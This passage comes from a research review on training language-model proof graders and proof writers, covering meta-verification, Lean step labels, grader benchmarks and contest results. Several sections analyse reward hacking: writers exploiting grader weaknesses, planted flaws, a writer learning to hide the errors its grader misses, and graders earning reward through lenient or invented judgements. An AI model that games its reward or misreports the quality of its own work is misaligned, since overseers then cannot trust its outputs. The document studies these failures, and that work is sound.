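| Three cases don't prove the pattern | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.51 |
| 1 + 3 + 5 is not 9 (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.90 |
| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.30 |
| No errors found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.90 |

Training with the score reward alone reinforces reporting an invented error as much as reporting the real one, while the full reward discourages reporting the invented error and more strongly reinforces reporting the real one.

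The last row has a rating of 1 because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore penalises invented errors, while only the score reward can penalise missed ones. On a proof worth 0.5, an analysis that finds nothing wrong and gives full marks earns 0.5, while one that gives the right score for an invented reason earns nothing. When a proof seems to have a small fault that the grader can't find, the grader does better by giving full marks.

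### What the meta-verifier measured

On proofs kept out of training, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from the grader learning which mistakes the meta-verifier overlooks.

The average could also rise if the grader reported fewer errors. The unchanged score accuracy is some evidence against this, since such a grader would have given flawed proofs too many points. But it also means the extra reward didn't make the scores more accurate. *DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't report expert ratings of the analyses from before and after the extra reward was added, which would have been a more independent measure.

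Researchers have applied the same idea outside mathematics. In *R-Align* (2026), a general-purpose judge earns a reward only if its verdict is right and a second model approves its reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also multiplies a reward for the verdict by one for the reasons. The drawback of multiplying is that a grader with the right verdict but bad reasons earns as little as one that got everything wrong. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to check images, reports substantially better results from separating the two rewards and having the model draw a box around each fault instead of describing it. In a proof, the grader could give the number of the faulty step, which is also easier to check than a written description.

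### Labelling proofs without people

As DeepSeek's proof writer improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, and labelling slowed down. The team first gave the experts several of the grader's analyses to work from. It then automated the process:

1. The grader analyses each proof *n* times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports an error, the system runs the meta-verification check *m* times. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of the checks support it.
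3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed error, the label is 1.
5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2. Five analyses find no problems, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. If the checks confirm both zeros, the label is 0. If they confirm only one analysis, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If they confirm none, the label is 1.

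This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The team says the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but gives no figure.

The method assumes that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and that the grader finds each error at least occasionally. If the grader finds a particular error in 30% of its analyses and the checks are always right, at least two of eight analyses will report it 74% of the time, and at least two of 32 will do so more than 99.9% of the time. If the grader never finds a proof's errors, the proof gets a label of 1 however many analyses the system runs, and the next round of training rewards the grader for missing them. Such proofs may be common, since 15% of the invalid proofs in the AdvancedMathBench test passed all eight readings by a trained grader. The meta-verifier can't help, because it only reviews errors that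 the grader has reported.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later use of meta-verification in training. The NVIDIA team fine-tuned the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model to imitate 414,890 worked examples, including 236,360 judgements of proofs and 52,016 reviews of such judgements. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning on 300 proofs labelled by a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The grader accepted a proof only if all eight of its judgements gave the proof full marks. Fine-tuning cut false acceptances from 31.6% to 4.5% but raised false rejections from 22.8% to 69.1%. Under the bell-curve model, the separation between valid and invalid proofs is about 1.2 standard deviations both times, so fine-tuning mostly made the grader stricter rather than better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.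 These figures are rough, partly because the team chose the test proofs using the fine-tuned model's own scores. The training examples also included proofs and revisions, so the separate effect of the reviews is unknown.

### A direct comparison with verdict-only training

Kong and colleagues trained two versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B and rewarded one only for its verdict. For the other, GPT-OSS-120B compared the grader's explanation with an expert's notes and gave credit on the VerifierBench scale, from 1 for finding every relevant error down to 0 for a wrong verdict. This check is more demanding than DeepSeek's because it uses a human answer as a reference, but it needs expert notes on every training proof.

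The table gives results for single readings of 94 VerifierBench proofs kept out of training. The last two rows show the version rewarded for its reasons when trained with additional data.

| Training | Recall | True negative rate | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.7 |
| Verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.8 |
| Verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 1.0 |
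| With extra expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 1.0 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.6 |

Verdict-only training lowered recall by 10.6 points and raised the true negative rate by 15.7. Rewarding sound reasons as well lowered recall by a similar 10.0 points but raised the true negative rate by 20.5. Verdict-only training therefore mostly made the grader stricter, while the reward for reasons also seems to have helped it catch more errors.

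The difference between the two rewards is small, though. If about half of the 94 proofs are invalid, as in VerifierBench as a whole, 4.8 points is two or three proofs. The team also trained the grader on other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the test measures how well it grades new proofs, but not necessarily proofs of new problems.

The scale still gives half credit for a correct rejection on mistaken grounds. Suppose a grader judges that a proof is probably invalid but can't find the error. Rejecting the proof earns 0.5 if it is invalid and nothing if it is valid, while accepting it earns 1 if it is valid. Rejection has the higher expected reward only if the probability that the proof is invalid exceeds two-thirds, compared with one-half under the verdict-only reward. Rewarding reasons therefore discourages unsupported rejections but doesn't rule them out.

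The extra labelled proofs made the grader stricter but no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. The team had picked these proofs because they were hard to judge, and most were invalid, so the grader learned to reject proofs more often.

The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples. The team had the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections, then kept the revisions that strong models such as GPT-5.5 accepted. Recall rose by almost 25 points, while the true negative rate fell by less than three. A better balance of valid and invalid examples explains some of the rise in recall, but balance alone should make a grader more lenient without making it better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. A possible explanation for the rest, which Kong and colleagues don't test, is that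 a repaired proof keeps most of the original's wording and layout. A grader trained on both versions therefore can't use style to tell which one is valid and has to rely on the part that changed.

### Step labels from Lean

The LeanPRM project, from October 2026, uses the proof checker Lean for supervision instead of experts. A Claude model writes each proof in ordinary sentences paired with formal steps, and Lean finds the first step that fails. The model never sees Lean's output while writing, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted its real mistakes, and it would have repaired them if it had seen the error messages.

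The reward has two parts:

0.7 × step reward + 0.3 × verdict reward.

For an invalid proof, the step reward is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Every step after the first error counts as incorrect. For a valid proof, the step reward is 1 if the grader labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

If the first error in a ten-step proof is in step 6, a grader that flags every step from step 6 on earns a reward of 1. A grader that flags everything from step 4 on correctly judges three of the five correct steps and all five incorrect ones, so it earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72. One that calls every step incorrect has the right verdict but earns only 0.3, and one that accepts the proof earns nothing. The grader has to write out its reasoning, but nothing checks it, so the grader could flag the right step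 for an invented reason and still earn the full reward.

Qwen3-4B trained this way on 10,264 of LeanPRM's 10,634 proofs did better on four of five benchmarks than the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. Besides the gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, it labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out LeanPRM proofs, compared with 60.3% after PRM800K and 48.2% before training. On PRMBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, it scored 47.4%, compared with 43.3% after PRM800K. Training on PRM800K worked better on ProcessBench. The comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than people's, because PRM800K consists of short solutions to problems with final answers, not proofs. The benefit in use was modest. When choosing among 16 proofs of the same olympiad problem, the grader trained on LeanPRM picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared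 with 32.4% for a random choice.

Lean's labels are much more reliable for valid proofs than for invalid ones. Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs from the unfiltered collection without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 labelled valid but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled invalid. Often the mathematics was fine and only the formal version had failed. The team then removed proofs recorded as failing for a formal reason, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, but some wrong labels remain.

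One of the published examples shows how such a label can mislead. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 23 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes up to 23, so the exponents in a number's factorisation have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even. Step 5 is the argument that more than 512 such numbers must include two with the same pattern, whose product is a square, and that one can remove this pair and repeat. Lean rejected the formal version, so step 5 is labelled "unjustified assumption", and a LeanPRM grader from a longer training run flagged it too. But the argument in words is sound. The error is in step 6, which counts a different square root for each pair, although 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The benchmark marks Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrong because the first error they flagged was in step 6.

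### Varied proofs and audited labels

Yang and colleagues' project, first released in February 2026 as Proof-RM, bases its reward only on the verdict, apart from a check for malformed text. It tries to prevent shortcuts by varying the proofs instead. For example, it has models fill in hidden steps of a reference solution, which produces gaps that are hard to notice.

The team treated each combination of problem source, method and writer as a batch and checked it in three rounds. Human judgements had to agree with the models' labels 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. By the end of the third round, people had read about 2.5% of the batch. Eighteen of 30 batches passed. The checks took people less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for checking every proof.

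Overall accuracy can't show whether the trained graders became more discerning or just stricter. The team's results by type of error help to answer this for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Type of error | Share of invalid proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
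| Made-up result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

The share of invalid proofs that the grader rejected rose from about 44% to 57%. Recall, calculated from this share and the overall accuracy, was about 90% both before and after. The separation between valid and invalid proofs therefore rose from about 1.2 standard deviations to 1.5, so the grader became better at telling them apart even though the reward ignored the mathematical reasons. The data seem to matter as much as the reward. A grader trained on the Open Proof Corpus from the same base model scored 64.6% on this test, below the untrained model's 71.6%. When Yang and colleagues reduced the variety of methods used to create proofs, their grader scored 69.9%, although that version also had less than a third of the data.

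Variety in the training proofs didn't remove every shortcut. Going by the team's published counts, someone who knew only which batch a proof came from could guess its label correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 66% for calling every proof valid. For example, all the original reference solutions are valid, but most of the proofs with filled-in steps are not.

The team also rewrote the test proofs in three other styles. The trained grader's accuracy was 76.8% on the originals, 68.5% in textbook style, 67.5% in research-article style and 58.2% in maths-forum style. If the forum versions kept the same labels, a grader that accepted every one would have scored about 59%. The gain from training also shrank, from 5.2 points on the originals to between 1.5 and 3.3 on the rewritten proofs. These drops suggest that the grader depends on style, but rewriting a proof can also change its argument,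 and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the grader became too lenient or too strict.

### Better reasons and the style hypothesis

A grader that identifies the fatal step and explains the error has probably checked that part of the argument. The gain Kong and colleagues got from rewarding reasons is therefore better evidence that the grader isn't judging by style alone than a rise in verdict accuracy would be. The evidence is still limited because it comes from a few proofs.

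A grader can also object that "this step lacks justification" in almost any proof without checking anything, and another model may well agree. The LeanPRM results show signs of this problem. On ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, the grader from the longer run flagged a step too early 158 times at one checkpoint, 236 at a later one and 379 at the last. In another published example, the same grader accepted an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, an error that all four commercial models in the study caught. Gains from rewarding reasons would be more convincing evidence of mathematical checking if they included catching errors of this kind, which anyone can confirm by calculating.

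Checks on a grader's reasons are only as reliable as whoever or whatever does the checking. Expert notes are the strongest standard here, though GPT-OSS-120B still has to match the explanations to them. Lean can verify the formal step exactly, but not the sentence beside it. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is a model judging another model's objections, and it may share that model's mistakes. For example, Moshkov and colleagues report that at the 2026 IMO, the NVIDIA system's own graders and the separate jury of three models both gave too much credit to its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official markers gave one point each.

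Checking reported errors also can't directly expose the mistake that the style hypothesis describes, which is accepting an invalid proof because it looks rigorous. In that case the grader reports no error, so a meta-verifier like DeepSeek's has nothing to check. Only an independent label, or a record of where the fatal error is, can show that the grader missed it.

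## Using the grader to train a proof writer

When a grader's scores are used as the reward for training a proof writer, a mistake in one score also changes what the writer produces next. Rewarding only final answers avoids this risk, so the case for using a grader depends partly on how much answer-only rewards improve reasoning.

### Rewarding final answers alone

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding only final answers with supervising each step on school-level word problems. The two methods produced about the same rate of wrong answers, and rewarding answers needed fewer labels. To get sound steps, however, they needed feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with right answers, they cut the share with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to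 3.4%.

Much more faulty reasoning remains on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for final answers, to 146 contest problems. The answer was right in 117 solutions (80.1%), but mathematics graduate students with contest experience judged only 58 of those to be sound throughout. On the 31 IMO problems, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues didn't examine the models before training, so their figures don't show whether training added or removed faulty reasoning.

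*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on problems with known answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer, so it favours models that guess. A program that picked AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

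The team's own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) and its answer are both right. If a model writes *G* solutions to a problem and *D* of them qualify, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) ÷ C(*G*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* things from *n*. Suppose two of four solutions have the right answer, but only one of those is sound. Pass@2 is 83% and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

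The untrained model caught up with the trained one under Pass@K as K grew, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gain was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The checker was a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Before Yang and colleagues trained what appears to be the same model, it rejected only about 44% of the invalid proofs in their test. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the checker's verdicts by hand, and the trained model being checked still scored well when it had to pass all of several checks. But repeated checks can't remove an error that the checker makes every time, and the checker may have favoured the trained model's way of writing.

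The team also argues mathematically that rewarding right answers could improve reasoning. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem. Thirty are sound, and 27 of those reach the right answer. The other 70 are flawed, but 28 of them also reach the right answer. GRPO gives each of the 55 right answers a weight of about +0.90 and each of the 45 wrong ones about −1.11. The average weight is then +0.70 for a sound solution and −0.30 for a flawed one. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

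However, each of the 28 flawed solutions with right answers gets the same +0.90 as a sound one. A flawed method that nearly always gives the right answer will therefore become more common. For example, guessing the sum of the first 100 odd numbers from three cases gives the right answer, 10,000, every time. And when every solution in a group has the right answer, they all get the same reward, so training no longer favours the sound ones. When the team repeated the training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, the checker still found flaws in a substantial share of its solutions.

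Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the written reasoning matters to the answer at all. They trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks and took two measurements, mainly on Qwen2.5-3B:

- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning short at each point, made the model answer, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability with the full reasoning. If the difference is always zero, the model had settled on its answer before it began reasoning.
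- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

Rewarding answers lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both without lowering accuracy.

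A proof is valid or invalid whatever role it played in the model's computation, so low causal importance isn't a fault. Low sufficiency is closer to a fault, because a reader can't check missing steps. But a sufficient explanation can still contain errors, and GPT-4o-mini can fill gaps.

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can make sound reasoning more common, but a lot of flawed reasoning can remain. This method also can't be used on problems that ask only for a proof.

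### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek used its grader, which it had trained to give sound reasons as well as accurate scores, to reward a proof writer. The team found that when the writer reviewed its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore had the writer produce a proof and then an assessment of it, and rewarded both. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the reward is

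format reward × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment reward).

The grader gives the proof score. The assessment reward is calculated like the grader's own reward in training, but uses the grader's score in place of the expert's. The table assumes correct formatting and a meta-verification rating of 1 throughout.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
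| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing it before finishing. But the reward compares the writer's assessment with the grader's score, not with the proof's actual correctness. If the grader misses a fatal error, a writer that claims its proof is perfect gets a reward of 1.00, while one that admits the error and scores its proof 0 gets 0.76. The writer can therefore learn to overlook the same errors as the grader.

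In each round, the team trained the grader first and then started the writer from the grader's weights. The grader's later training included the writer's newer proofs, which helps it stay accurate as the writer changes. However, the shared starting point may cause both models to miss the same kinds of errors.

For the competition tests, the final model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

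| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, plus partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. These results are fairly good evidence that the model hadn't just learned to get invalid proofs past its grader, because the fully solved problems were ones where a proof had passed all 64 analyses. On the others, the model could usually identify the real faults in its proofs. But the set has only 24 problems, and all were public before the model's release in November 2025. Requiring 64 passes also filters out proofs that the grader accepts only occasionally, so the contest results don't show how often an ordinary proof with a good score is invalid.

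DeepSeek's comparison of single attempts is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own final grader marked the proofs. Across 91 problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. Qu and colleagues later ran a test with a grader from another company, Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench, close to the 58.7% for Gemini 3 Pro's own proofs.

### QED-Nano: a small writer trained with marking schemes

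Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano, a proof writer with only 4 billion parameters, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The model first learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. During reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-20B scored its proofs from 0 to 7 using marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. The team chose this grader because it was cheap and fast and did nearly as well as GPT-OSS-120B.

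Gemini 3 Pro graded the final proofs. The table gives scores in percent. IMO-AnswerBench contains problems with known answers, and QED-Nano had no training on answer-only questions.

| Version | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With extra search at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

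Most of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added half a point there, well within the variation between runs, but almost 12 points on ProofBench. One possible reason for the larger gain is that the writer learned what ProofBench's style of marking rewards, since the training schemes and the training grader's prompt both follow the methods of Ma and colleagues, who created ProofBench.

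The ten-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench suggests that the model learned more than good presentation, which can't make a wrong numerical answer correct. But some of this gain may come from finishing more solutions. After imitation, the model often produced rambling responses of hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially on failed attempts, and reinforcement learning shortened them.

Gemini 3 Pro is a different model from the training grader, GPT-OSS-20B, but it isn't fully independent of the training process. It wrote the marking schemes used in training, and the team treated its scores as correct in one of the two tests for choosing the training grader. A bias shared by the two models could therefore raise both the training reward and the final score.

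The team looked for exploitation by having an experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems, though the model occasionally gave slightly higher marks. The one large disagreement was over a proof for problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, written by the version with extra search. This proof relied on heavy computation, and the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team doesn't consider this deliberate exploitation, because other models often tried a similar approach. But training can reinforce proofs that are hard to check regardless of intent, and the other models' training may have favoured the same approach.

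Solutions that look more rigorous aren't always more correct. The team tried a search method adapted from DeepSeekMath-V2, in which QED-Nano grades and revises its own solutions. This lowered its score on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%. The method rejected solutions that skipped details and sometimes replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were less accurate. The same method raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

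### The Nemotron recipe and the 2026 IMO

Moshkov and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a proof writer, but they set the weight of the self-assessment to zero and rewarded only the proof. The training set had 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts, as graded by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

During training, GPT-5.5 graded the writer's proofs of 133 other problems, and the scores it gave rose along with the training reward. This is some evidence that the writer wasn't only exploiting its training grader, because an outside grader's scores would then probably have leveled off or fallen.

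The team also compared complete systems built from the model before and after reinforcement learning. Each system wrote, checked and revised its own proofs of 30 problems, 20 of them previously unpublished. The team's jury of three outside models gave the trained system 180 of 210 points and the untrained one 162. The difference may not come only from better proof writing, because reinforcement learning had also made the model a much stricter grader. Its false acceptances fell from 31.6% to 12.4%, and its false rejections rose from 22.8% to 64.2%. The untrained system may also have been at a disadvantage because the team used an early run of the untrained model to choose the problems and included ten that it hadn't solved.

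The strongest evidence comes from the 2026 IMO, where official markers graded the proofs of new problems. The submitted system combined the original model, a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version trained by imitation. It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Its graders had unanimously accepted proofs of four problems, and all four received full marks. The graders hadn't accepted the other two proofs, which they and the jury both overrated by only about two points in total.

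The unanimous rule still let some flawed proofs through. On the 30 development problems, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One lost a point over a formality. The other received zero because it relied on a false claim of symmetry, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions of the model had given this proof full marks in all eight of their judgements. A writer trained with one of these versions as its grader would earn the full reward for such a proof every time.

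### How training finds a grader's weaknesses

A flaw spreads during training only if the writer produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the rate at which the writer produces a flaw by the rate at which the grader accepts it to get the flaw's "exposure", which is how often it earns a reward. In the invented example below, the flaw that the grader accepts most often has the lowest exposure.

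| Flaw | Share of proofs with it | Share of those accepted | Rewards per 1,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard step called obvious | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| A circular argument | 2% | 60% | 12 |
| A false theorem that the grader always believes | 0.1% | 100% | 1 |

To test this idea, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with language models as graders, which compared its answers with known ones. Before training, they measured how often the writer produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often each grader accepted it. The writer exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

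The researchers had to plant these flaws in the writer's earlier training, because it almost never produced them naturally. In control runs without planted flaws, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Proof writers, by contrast, often produce invalid proofs on hard problems without any planting. Ordinary mathematical errors could therefore turn up in training much more often than these flaws did, though this experiment didn't test proofs.

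All the exploitation happened on hard problems. This fits how GRPO weights proofs. If the grader accepts 12 of 16 proofs, each accepted proof gets a weight of +0.58. If it accepts only one, that proof gets +3.87. If the grader accepts a single proof on a problem that the writer can't solve, that proof will be invalid, and the update will strongly reinforce it.

Choosing problems of moderate difficulty reduces this danger. Qu et al. and Moshkov et al. both removed problems that the starting model never solved. But in both cases a language model decided which attempts had succeeded, so a problem would pass the filter even if the only proofs the grader accepted were invalid.

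Fixing the first weakness may not be enough. In several runs, a second flaw replaced the first later in training. The second flaw usually had a higher acceptance rate, which gives it an advantage once most of the writer's proofs contain the first.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In a simple model, the speed of learning is proportional to

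1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

For GPT-5.5's rates on AdvancedMathBench, 26.7% and 21.1%, this comes to 0.52, so a writer would learn about half as fast as with a perfect grader. False acceptances that the writer can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because they can stop or even reverse progress while the reward keeps rising.

Proof graders make systematic errors. Ospanov and colleagues describe a flawed proof to which human markers gave 1 point. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 2.9 points without a reference solution or marking scheme, but 7 points in all 16 attempts with both. It objected that one inequality lacked a derivation when grading without them, but called the same step "clear and valid" when it had them. A marking scheme makes scores more accurate on average, but a proof writer trained on those scores could learn to repeat flaws that the grader wrongly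 accepts.

Partial credit also gives the writer a way to raise its reward without producing a valid proof. In *QEDBENCH*, model graders often identified a fatal error and still gave generous marks for the rest of the proof. GRPO compares proofs of the same problem, so if all of them are invalid, the writer learns to imitate the one with the most partial credit. This helps if the marks reflect real progress towards a solution, but not if they reflect only effort or polish.

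Some evidence suggests that polish earns marks. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements between experts and a grader that had no reference solution or marking scheme. In 80% of them, the proof had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a model with a grader of individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing can damage an argument, so style may not explain all of that loss, but the style hypothesis predicts a loss of this kind.

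A grader can also become less reliable as the writer improves. In another study in the review, a grader without reference solutions rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The researchers compared different models rather than one model at different stages of training, so the drop during training could be smaller.

The grader that Mahdavi and colleagues trained got better at grading proofs but became no more precise on problems with known answers. Given these findings, a proof writer trained against it might learn to justify its steps more fully without making fewer mathematical errors.

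### Telling real gains from learned style

A rising training reward doesn't show that the proof writer is improving, because the reward also rises when the writer finds a weakness in the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the two using an artificial task in which the reward depends only on the last part of an answer. A full check of the answer shows whether it is correct, so the researchers can track reward and correctness separately during training.

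No program can make the full check for proofs in ordinary language, so blind human markers have to do it. A sound test would go as follows:

1. Choose new problems that nobody used in training, and don't use either version's results to select them.
2. Have the writer produce proofs before and after reinforcement learning, with the same prompt and the same amount of computation. Don't let the training grader pick the best ones.
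3. Mix the proofs together and remove anything that identifies the version. The markers shouldn't see any model's comments or scores.
4. Have two people mark each proof independently.
5. Run the training grader on the same proofs and compare its measured gain with the markers' gain.

Suppose the training grader's average score rises from 30% to 50%. If the blind markers' average rises from 25% to 44%, nearly all of the gain reflects better proofs. If their average rises only to 27%, the writer has mostly learned to produce what the grader accepts.

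People can be swayed by style too, so it helps to add problems with known answers, where presentation can't affect the score. The test also needs far more than six IMO problems. Researchers would need about 385 proofs from each version, if every proof came from a different problem, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of valid proofs. Using the same problems for both versions would usually reduce that number.

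An independent model is a cheaper substitute for human markers and can run throughout training. It should come from a different company than the training grader, and it should not have been used to write the marking schemes, label the training proofs or choose the problems. GPT-5.5 nearly filled this role in the Nemotron project. People should still mark a random sample of the proofs that both models accept, because comparing the two models' scores can't reveal an error that both miss.

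## How far a verdict can be trusted

Having a second grader check the first is useful only if the second one's verdicts are reliable. In mid-2026, Kong and colleagues tested models on VerifierBench, their set of 888 expert-annotated proofs. Even the strictest models accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs.

### Scores on VerifierBench

The table gives the share of valid proofs each model accepted and the share of invalid proofs it rejected. Separation is the bell-curve measure used earlier, in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of 45 doctoral-level problems that the model could itself prove, according to the team's trained grader.

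| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Separation | Doctoral problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 1.3 | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 1.4 | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.8 | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 1.2 | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 1.5 | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.5 | 17.8% |
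| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.4 | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.5 | 40.0% |

The rejection rates range from 38% to 73%, but the separations for all models except GPT-5.2 lie between 1.2 and 1.5. GPT-OSS-120B could prove almost none of the doctoral problems, yet it distinguished valid proofs from invalid ones about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Choosing among these models therefore mostly means choosing how strict the grader should be. Each separation is estimated from a single pair of rates, so small differences between them mean little.

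Acceptances are also more reliable from a strict grader than from a lenient one, but rejections are less reliable. Suppose half the proofs being graded are valid. A proof that GPT-5.5, the stricter grader, accepts then has a 75% chance of being valid, compared with 61% for one that Opus 4.8 accepts. A proof that GPT-5.5 rejects still has a 22% chance of being valid, compared with 9% for one that Opus 4.8 rejects.

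A smaller model trained to grade proofs can do better than GPT-5.5, at least on familiar problems. On 94 held-out proofs, the team's trained grader, which read each proof eight times, accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones.

### Newer models on research-level proofs

In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer graders (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) on proofs from a public challenge held in July and August 2026. The challenge posed two open conjectures and eight number theory problems that the organisers had solved but whose solutions they had not published. Participants sent 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code.

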